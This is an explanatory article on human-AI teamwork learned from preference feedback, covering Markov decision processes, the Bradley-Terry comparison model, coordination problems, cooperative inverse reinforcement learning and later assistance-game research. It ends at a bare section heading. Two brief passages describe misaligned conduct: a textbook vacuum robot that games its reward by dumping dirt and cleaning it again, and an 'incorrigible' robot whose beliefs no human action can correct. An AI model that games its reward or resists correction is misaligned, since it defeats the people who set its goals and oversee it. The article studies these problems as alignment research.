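# Human-AI teamwork learned from preference feedback, modelled as a cooperative game

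## Background: learning from comparisons, and games with a shared payoff

Human-AI teamwork learned from preference feedback is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A person and an AI agent work on the same task, but only the person knows what counts as doing it well. The agent has to learn this by showing the person two recorded stretches of their joint behaviour and asking which was better. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, modelled this as a two-player game with a shared payoff, the Human-AI PbRL Cooperation Game, where PbRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. They adapted a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement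 Learning*, in which only the human knows the reward. The game draws on older work on learning rewards from comparisons and on games whose players share a payoff.

### States, actions and returns

For a user study, Bhambri and colleagues built a small computer-game kitchen in which a player fetches onions, cooks them in an oven and carries the soup to a counter in a dish. In the simplest case, a robot does all of this alone. A state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it holds and how far along the soup is. An action is a single move, such as stepping left or picking up an onion. After each action the kitchen enters a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the kitchen reached that state. The word "Markov" refers to this restriction.

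A reward function attaches a number to each step, say 20 points for a delivered soup and nothing otherwise. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. These pieces, together with a rule for where things start, make up what Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and the field at large call a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it names an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of everything the policy earns:

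return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a 20-point delivery ten steps away adds about 7 points to the return from the present state.

Garrido-Merchán works out the smallest interesting case, a corridor of three cells. Each attempted step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell earns 1, and γ is again 0.9. The expected return from the middle cell, V, satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because after a failed step the agent is still in the middle cell and its future return is discounted once. This gives V ≈ 0.98, and the same reasoning gives about 0.86 for the first cell. Solving a Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected return, which here is to keep going right.

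### Learning the reward from comparisons

All of this assumes that the reward function is given, but for many ordinary tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim can lead to behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

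A person could instead demonstrate the task, and some methods recover a reward from demonstrations. These methods are of little use when the person cannot do the task, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. The person could also score each step of the agent's behaviour, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone could score. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them (a learned function that stands in for the human's reward), and trained the agent on the model's output.

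People were asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because they gave comparisons more consistently. In simulated robot tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari video games, neither approach was consistently better.

People compare trajectory segments, which are short recorded stretches of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person could pick one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the data. Bhambri and colleagues use only a label of 0 or 1 to record which segment the person chose.

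To get from labels to rewards, the method needs an assumption about how a person with a given reward function in mind would choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A, added up over its steps. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Dividing through by exp R(A) shows that only the difference d = R(A) − R(B) matters:

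P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

If the two segments are worth the same, the formula gives 0.5. If A is worth 1 point more, it gives 0.73, and if A is worth 2 points more, it gives 0.88. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds in favour of A by e, about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings. Because only the difference matters, segments worth 3 and 2 give the same prediction as segments worth 103 and 102. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before training on them. They also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, since real choices do not follow the formula exactly.

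Fitting the reward model is then an ordinary prediction problem. Let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

loss = −[ y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A) ],

and training adjusts the reward model so as to make the total over all labelled pairs as small as possible. Suppose the model currently rates A one point above B. If the person indeed chose A, the loss is 0.31; if the person chose B, it is 1.31. With a two-point gap the figures are 0.13 and 2.13. A confident model gains a little when it is right and pays heavily when it is wrong, and this pushes the learned rewards towards values that make the recorded choices likely. For a tie Christiano and colleagues put half the weight on each answer, and the loss is then smallest when the two segments have equal reward.

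With 700 comparisons, the agent came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons from people, it matched or beat training on the real score in some games but never cleared the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. These results call for some caution because each curve based on real human labels comes from a single training run, and the researchers labelled the backflip comparisons themselves. Still, the method clearly needed little human feedback, since people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

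*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses comparisons between trajectories and keeps the form of the preference formula, but replaces the exponential of the reward with the probability that the policy assigns to each trajectory.

### Two players and one payoff

Adding a second cook to the kitchen leaves the states unchanged, but each step now involves two actions, one from the human and one from the AI, and the next state depends on both. Garrido-Merchán calls this a stochastic game or, equivalently, a Markov game. In general, each player has their own reward function, but in the games relevant here the players share one, so both earn the same reward at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as "a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs", and Bhambri and colleagues adopt the phrase.

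In this literature, a "cooperative game" is a game with a common payoff. Economists use the term for games in which players form coalitions and then divide what the coalition has produced. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of the economists' kind, in which three workers clear a warehouse. Working alone, the first two move 10 pallets each and the third moves 4; the first two together move 26, either of them with the third moves 16, and all three move 36. One standard way to divide the credit for the 36 is the Shapley value, which averages what each worker adds over every order in which the three might arrive. The first two get 14.67 each and the third gets 6.67. In a common-payoff game there is no need to divide the total, because each player receives the whole 36.

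In a two-player game, the expected return depends on both the human's policy and the AI's. A high return shows that the two policies work well together, but not that either is good in general. A best response is the policy with the highest expected return when the other player's policy is fixed. If the human's policy is fixed, the AI can find its best response by treating the human as part of the environment. The probability of moving from one state to the next, given the AI's action, is then an average over the actions the human might take, weighted by how often the human takes them. Garrido-Merchán proves that the result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policy is the best response. If the human's policy changes while the AI is learning, the proof does not apply and the usual guarantees no longer hold.

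The best response can vary greatly with the partner. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players each choose one of three actions, once, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell. The last column shows a player's average payoff for each action when the partner picks at random.

| Player's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z | Average, random partner |
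|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −20 | 0 | −3.33 |
| Y | −20 | 6 | 0 | −4.67 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

Against a partner who plays X, the best response is X, and both players earn 10. Against the random partner, the best response is Z, the cautious choice. If both players assume a random partner, they settle on Z and earn 4, and neither can then do better by switching alone. This happens even though their interests don't conflict, and a planner who controlled both players would get them 10. The cause is the size of the penalty. If it were below 6 instead of 20, X would be the best response to the random partner as well.

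### The coordination problem

Two players can fail to coordinate even when both can see which policy pairs are best and are willing to aim for them, because there may be more than one best pair. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, gives the example of two agents who can each go left or right. Both earn 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 if they do not, so left-left and right-right are equally good. If each agent tosses a coin, they meet half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Neither can do better by changing only its own policy, because left and right both earn 0.5 against a partner who tosses a coin. The pair of coin-tossing policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other, even though it earns only half the best possible payoff.

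Boutilier groups the ways agents can coordinate under communication, convention and learning. The agents can tell each other what they intend. A designer can impose a rule, such as driving on the right. Or the agents can play repeatedly and respond to what they have seen, which works but can be clumsy. Suppose one agent goes left and the other goes right in the first round. Each expects the other to repeat that move, so both switch and they miss each other again. Each has now seen the other choose each side once, so only in the third round do they get another even chance of meeting. Once they meet, each expects the other to choose the same side again, so they keep meeting.

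When an AI has to work with people, its success with one partner is weak evidence that it will succeed with the next. Garrido-Merchán imagines two training runs that each produce a pair of agents with a perfect score. One pair always sends the symbol 0, and the other always sends 1. A new pair made of one agent from each run scores zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would arise in their own game if there were several optimal policy pairs, and leave it to future work.

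### When the person who judges also acts

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the human only watched clips and stated preferences between them. They described this setting as a special case of the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the human's only move is to state a preference. In the kitchen task of Bhambri and colleagues, the human also plays, so the segments being labelled record both players' actions, and the reward model has to score the state together with both actions.

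Two segments can show the AI making the same moves to carry a bowl to a passing station. In one, the human picks up the bowl there. In the other, the human has already fetched a bowl from the dispenser, so the AI's trip is wasted. A person comparing the two would presumably prefer the first, but a reward model that took only the AI's moves as input could not account for that preference.

The AI's results also depend on the human. It follows from the definition of a best response that a different human policy gives the AI a different decision process, even when the reward stays the same. Bhambri and colleagues tested this in simulated driving and locomotion tasks, with a program in place of the human. The team's returns fell when the program switched between three policies from one training episode to the next. Returns were also much lower when the AI could not observe the program's actions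 and had to fill in random ones. An AI trained this way learns to work with the random partner from the payoff table, but then has to work with a different partner.

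## The game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In this game, a human and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Later papers mostly call it an assistance game. In this literature, "robot" means any AI agent.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that watched someone every morning could learn this way that the person values coffee, but it shouldn't then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is to earn reward for the human, and this aim stays the same as the robot learns about the reward.

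The older technique also assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would behave differently, perhaps by showing it where the spare coffee is, or by letting it try and accepting some bad coffee. An assistance game can model this teaching because the human's actions matter both for what they achieve and for what the robot learns from them.

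### The pieces of the game

A cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the definition. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The human and the robot prepare the meal together, but the human can't tell the robot which meal they want.

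| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new ingredients join the ones already there |
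| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Sandwich or soup |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 for completing the meal that θ names, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities for the state and θ | Nothing is ready, and each meal is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | How much less a later reward counts |

Most of these pieces belong to any common-payoff game. The new one is θ, which stands for whatever the robot doesn't know about the reward. It can be the name of a meal, a single number or a long list of numbers. Both players know the formula R and the starting probabilities P₀. The robot therefore begins with a prior over θ, which is a probability for each possible value, and the human knows this prior. θ stays the same during the game. The definition also assumes that the human knows θ exactly, though real people may not.

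The game starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ, but the robot does not. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward R for that step, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so it can't learn from the rewards it receives. Unlike in preference learning, the robot also can't ask the human questions, so it can learn about θ only from the human's actions.

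R has no term that rewards the human for teaching or the robot for learning. Both still happen in a good policy pair, because a robot that knows more about θ gets more reward for both players.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

An optimal policy pair has the highest expected return, averaged over the possible starting states and values of θ. Finding one is generally extremely hard when the two agents know different things, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen and what the other might conclude from it. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and general algorithms for solving it need doubly exponential time.

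Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is much easier than this. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives each player an instruction that may depend on that player's private information. The robot has none, so its instruction is an action, such as "prepare meat". The human's only private information is θ, so the human's instruction is a rule such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator then learns something about θ from the ingredient the human prepares.

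Because the coordinator is a single agent that cannot see the whole state, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which researchers already had algorithms. The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ. If there are two possible meals, the POMDP has twice as many states as the kitchen. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had observed so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

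What the coordinator carries from one step to the next is a belief, a probability for each value of θ. Bayes' rule updates it after each human action:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with this θ would act this way.

Suppose the two meals are equally likely at first. A human who wants a sandwich always starts with bread, while one who wants soup starts with bread half the time and tomatoes the other half. If the human starts with bread, the weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sandwich and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for soup, so the probability that the human wants a sandwich rises to two thirds. If the human starts with tomatoes, it falls to zero.

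The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can maintain the same belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal policy pair depends on the past only through the current state and this belief, which makes the belief a sufficient statistic. If two different histories lead to the same state and belief, the robot can act the same way after both.

The update is demanding, though, because the robot has to know the human's policy to work out the probability that a human with a given θ would act in a certain way.

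### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed with a small example that the human's best policy can differ from the one an expert would follow alone. A human and a robot make staples and paperclips. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start.

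The robot chooses last, so it picks the option with the highest expected reward under its belief about θ. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot needs only the mean of that belief, m. It expects 90(1 − m) from staples, 90m from paperclips and 50 from the mixture. Staples are best when m is below 4/9, paperclips when it is above 5/9, and the mixture in between.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human simply makes the most valuable pair of items. Such a human makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

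Now let θ be 0.49, so that a staple is worth 0.51, slightly more than a paperclip. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 more, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, those items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the human has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. This choice lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.10.

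If θ is much lower, this isn't worth doing, because the human really does want staples. The change comes where the two totals are equal. Two staples from the human and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed choice is worth 51 whatever θ is. So

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

The same calculation for paperclips, 92θ = 51, gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each whenever θ lies between these two values, whereas an expert working alone would have reason to do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

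The robot has no reason to change its own behaviour in response. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and still makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, it infers that θ is close to 0.5 and still makes 50 of each. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. The expert's policy is not a best response, because once the robot has adapted to it, the human can do better by departing from it.

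The example proves that acting well in isolation is not always the best way to teach, but the gain in this example is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert's policy gives a total of 69 and the teaching policy about 69.27. The two policies choose differently for only about one value of θ in nine, and near the edges of the range where they differ, the two choices are worth almost the same.

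In a test of the idea on a larger problem, the robot had to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. In the first half of each game, the human moved around the grid while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random cell and had control. Programs played both the human and the robot. The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain how much time the human spent near certain landmarks.

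One version of the human program maximized reward. The other weighed the reward along a path against how badly the path would mislead the robot. To measure this, it calculated the average time a person with the true θ would spend near each landmark and penalized paths that departed from those averages. In the illustrated example, the grid has two areas of high reward. The second version visited both, whereas the first went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

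They ran both programs on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 landmarks. Teaching gave better results on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. On the other two, which compared the inferred reward with the true one, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks. The teaching program did best when the robot expected the human's behaviour to be somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfection couldn't tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path.

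This is good evidence that a robot running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would benefit from a teacher. It isn't evidence about people, because the teacher was a program with a precise θ to convey and a correct model of how the robot would interpret its path.

### Solving larger games

The coordinator's problem has a manageable number of hidden states but a great many actions, because at each step the coordinator has to pick a complete rule for the human, with an action for every possible θ. If the human has three actions and there are six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's three actions gives the coordinator 2,187 possible actions.

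Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this. Planning algorithms of this kind start from the end of the game and work back, using the Bellman update, which defines the value of a plan as the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. A plan for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each human action, so for each θ the algorithm can find the human's best action and ignore every rule that prescribes a different one. It then has to search only over the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this never discards the optimal solution.

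The two methods were timed on the cooking task with two ingredients, which gives each player three actions. The standard method ran out of memory when there were more than three recipes.

| Recipes | Action combinations, standard update | Time, standard update | Time, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
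| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update also works when the human does not always pick the best action, as long as the human's choices follow a known pattern that depends on the actions' values. In one common pattern, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the human picks the better option. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with segments in place of actions.

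In the solutions, the human communicates by choosing ingredients. If the human wants soup, the optimal first move is to prepare tomatoes, which don't belong in a sandwich. If the human wants a sandwich, the optimal first move is to do nothing, although a cook working alone would have no reason to wait. Bread and meat go into both meals, so preparing either could confuse the robot. When the human waits, a robot that knows the policy can infer that they want a sandwich, because they would have started on the tomatoes if they wanted soup.

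With three ingredients, the pairs that communicated in this way always made the right meal. Pairs failed up to half the time when the human cooked as if alone and the robot inferred the goal from that. With four recipes and a human who made noisy choices, pairs still made the right meal more than 90% of the time if the human taught the robot, compared with about 40% if the human didn't. Programs again played the human in these tests, but Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with people, which they describe as very preliminary, and saw some signs that people teach a robot they are working with.

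Real tasks have far more than six possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which the assistant helps the human build a house without seeing the human's plan. The complete block-by-block plan is θ. On a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block, there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. The reward is +1 for a block that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 for one that takes it further away.

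No one can compute an optimal policy pair for a game of this size, so Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's policy and looked for the assistant's best response to it, which is again a POMDP. This required a human model, a program that builds the way people do. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight candidate models. Models trained only to earn reward built much too fast. After five minutes, one had finished 96% of the house, compared with 42% for people. Models that only imitated people's recorded actions were too slow, finishing 13 to 18%. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 44%.

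PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly and loses reward, so it mainly learns to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It trains a neural network to predict the type of block in each cell of the finished house and the human's next action, and also to choose good moves and estimate how well the game is going. It then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations before it moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

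In an early test with a human model that only imitated people, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant built 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues then used the better human model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. The first, like the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, predicted what the human would do next and did it when its confidence was high. They further trained the second on recordings of an experienced player helping someone.

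| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an experienced helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In another test, each participant built the same house several times: alone, with the assistant that imitated a helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.1 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

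These are the strongest results so far for an assistance game with real people, and the houses were new to the assistant. But the method needed a large collection of example plans and a formula that scores every block against the plan. The training program also had the right plan and could use it to correct the assistant's guesses. None of this would be available for a task whose reward nobody can write down. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test an assistant trained on human preferences. They point out that the usual methods assume a single agent, and that it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more useful than a step up.

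### When the players have not agreed beforehand

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an optimal policy pair as the best that the human and the robot can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human learns θ. In the cooking task, the two would have to agree in advance that doing nothing means "sandwich". The coordinator in the proof can impose such a rule on both players, but nobody can program a person to follow one. The researchers say that this is infeasible in reality, though they suggest that the solutions could help train people to be better teachers. Getting two separate players to arrive at matching policies is the coordination problem that Boutilier described.

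*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the players can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees. It therefore gets more information than the robot in the original game, which didn't see its rewards. But the assistant still can't tell what a different response would have earned, since that depends on θ.

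To measure how well the pair does over many rounds, they define assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that someone would choose in hindsight, knowing every θ that came up. Regret is measured against a fraction α of that pair's reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast learning algorithms for both players with α equal to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With these algorithms, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the players earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

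Even when both players want the same thing, guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible reward is hard because there are so many possible policies. Suppose a human may want any one of 100 dishes but has only three signals, and a robot can serve one of many trays, each with a different selection of dishes. The reward is 1 if the tray includes the dish the human wants. Three signals can select at most three trays, so the best policy pair uses the three trays that together cover the most dishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard. A fast learning algorithm that guaranteed a larger fraction in assistance games would also do so for maximum coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised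 algorithms could solve a huge class of problems believed to be hard.

The same example shows where the number comes from. If we choose k trays one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new dishes, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are more elaborate but depend on the same kind of diminishing returns.

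In this method, the human plans policies for both players, as if controlling both, and then follows the human's part of the plan. The assistant learns separately how to respond to each human action. This works because the human rarely changes plans, which gives the assistant time to catch up. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players share a code from the start, in which certain sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, regret grows only as T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions, average regret per round is about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. Nobody yet knows whether players can achieve the T^(1/2) rate without agreeing on a code.

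The theorems assume that the human follows the prescribed algorithm, so they don't show how an ordinary person and an assistant would coordinate. They also assume that the human's preferences don't react to how the game goes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can react, there are games in which any pair of learners falls short of the best fixed pair by a constant amount per round, however long they play.

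Few people would want to report the reward to an assistant after every round. Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, study a helper that sees only the other agent's actions and never tries to reconstruct the objective. They prove that repeated play still leads to optimal policies if the cost that both agents want to reduce has no abrupt changes in slope and is flat only at its minimum. These conditions suit problems of smooth adjustment better than choices between separate options. The helper's behaviour converged in experiments with people and in a task where the other agent was a reinforcement learning program balancing a pole on a cart.

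In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) instead have both players reason from the same obvious starting point. Their example is a building task with two possible targets. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds a third, and the robot sees this and adds the fourth. Target A needs both new blocks at the side, while target B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

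The reasoning has four steps:

1. Imagine a human who builds as if alone. For A, this human always starts at the side. For B, either position will do, so the human picks each half the time.
2. Imagine a robot that expects such a human. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.2 in A. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises that belief to only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still thinks B more likely, so it tends to put its own block on top.
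3. Imagine a human who anticipates this robot, and allows for it sometimes choosing the worse option. If the human wants B, starting on top now has an expected reward of about 1.76, against 1.32 for starting at the side, because it leaves the robot in less doubt. If the human wants A, starting at the side is better, at 0.68 against −0.24.
4. The actual robot assumes that it is working with the human of step 3. A block at the side means A, a block on top means B, and the robot completes the right target.

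Step 3 has to allow for mistakes because, if the imagined robot always took the option it thought better, both of the human's moves would earn the same reward for either target. The human's choice of move would then give no information about the target.

Robotics researchers call a human pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the robot, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets the human's actions that way. A human who wants A cannot get it with the robot of step 2, which builds on top if the human starts at the side and at the side if the human starts on top. Lazarski and Fisac show that this happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, however rational it assumes the human is. They call such a robot incorrigible because no action by the human can correct it.

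They prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal policy pair if every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. The computing time then grows only with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip example does not meet these conditions, because signalling reduces the reward by 0.02. At θ = 0.49, a fully informed robot would make 50 of each after the human's two staples, for a total of 51.02. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on the two-target example, without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs for a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality.

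An old objection to pragmatic robots is that they do badly with people who aren't trying to teach. The payoffs in the example are simple enough for us to check this. If the starting belief of 0.2 in A is accurate, the human wants A one time in five, and the average rewards, out of a possible 2, are as follows.

| Robot | With a human who teaches | With a human who builds as if alone |
|---|---|---|
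| Expects a human who builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expects a human who teaches | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot loses in the last column because a human who wants B and isn't thinking about signals starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds A. In this example, it does better only if more than half of its partners teach. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is still preferable because it gives people more control over the outcome. A person who learns how the robot interprets each move can get it to build either target, whereas the other robot will never build A. An experiment with people is needed to test whether they would learn this quickly enough.

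## The game with preference queries and the role of each player

In the cooking and house-building games, the robot learns what the human wants by watching them act. In the Cooperation Game, the AI can show the human two recordings of joint behaviour and ask which is better. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper that defines the game, uses the example of Baxter, a two-armed robot, to explain why this helps. The human controls the arm holding a peg and has already decided where to take the peg. The AI controls the other arm, which holds a square plate with a hole in it, and has to bring the plate to the same place so that the peg goes in. The human wants the AI to hold the plate level, arrive in time and approach slowly for safety, but the AI knows none of this.

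To demonstrate, the human would have to move the plate, but the arm they control is holding the peg. They could perhaps swap arms, but then nobody would be moving the peg, and the right way to move the plate depends on where the peg is. The human could also explain in words, but Bhambri and colleagues expected this to require expert knowledge of how the robot works and a reliable way to turn the explanation into a reward function. Choosing between two videos requires neither. If the plate is tilted in one and level in the other, the human can pick the level one without knowing how to steer the arm. However, a single answer gives the AI little information. If the plate also moves faster in the video with the tilt, the answer doesn't show whether the human objected to the tilt or the speed, and the AI has to query other pairs to find out.

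### The definition in a small kitchen

In a simplified version of the kitchen task, the soup is ready and each player makes one decision. The human either takes a bowl from the passing station (T) or fetches one from the dispenser (F). At the same time, the AI either passes a bowl (P) or loads onions for the next soup (O). Both players receive the same payoff. The payoff values are invented for illustration.

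| | AI passes a bowl (P) | AI loads onions (O) |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes a passed bowl (T) | 10 | 0 |
| Human fetches a bowl (F) | 4 | 8 |

If the human waits at the passing station and the AI doesn't pass a bowl, nobody serves the soup and the team earns nothing. If the human fetches a bowl while the AI passes another, the team serves the soup but the AI's trip is wasted. TP and FO are both Nash equilibria, because neither player can do better by switching alone, but FO earns 2 less than TP.

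Bhambri and colleagues define the Cooperation Game with the following pieces:

- S is the set of world states. In the small kitchen there are two, before and after the players choose.
- Aᴴ is the set of actions open to the human, here T and F.
- Aᴿ is the set of actions open to the AI, here P and O.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Here every pair of choices ends the game.
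- R_θ is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, here the numbers in the table.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes no difference when there is only one decision.

The revised version adds two entries that describe the human partner. Human Flexibility is the number of policies the human is willing to follow, and Access to Human Policy is the share of training steps for which the AI can obtain the human's real actions.

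The reward includes the team's objective, the human's own objectives, the AI's objectives and the way the human wants the AI to behave. In the peg task, the team's objective is to get the peg into the hole, and the slow approach is a preference about the AI's behaviour. A person who disliked being handed things by a robot could give TP a value of 6 instead of 10, even if the soup came just as quickly.

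The human and the AI have identical payoffs because the human's reward also measures how well the AI has done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to find incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. The robot in their model has no desires of its own, and the only difficulty is that it doesn't know the reward. If people could write the reward down, they could program it in.

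### What each player does

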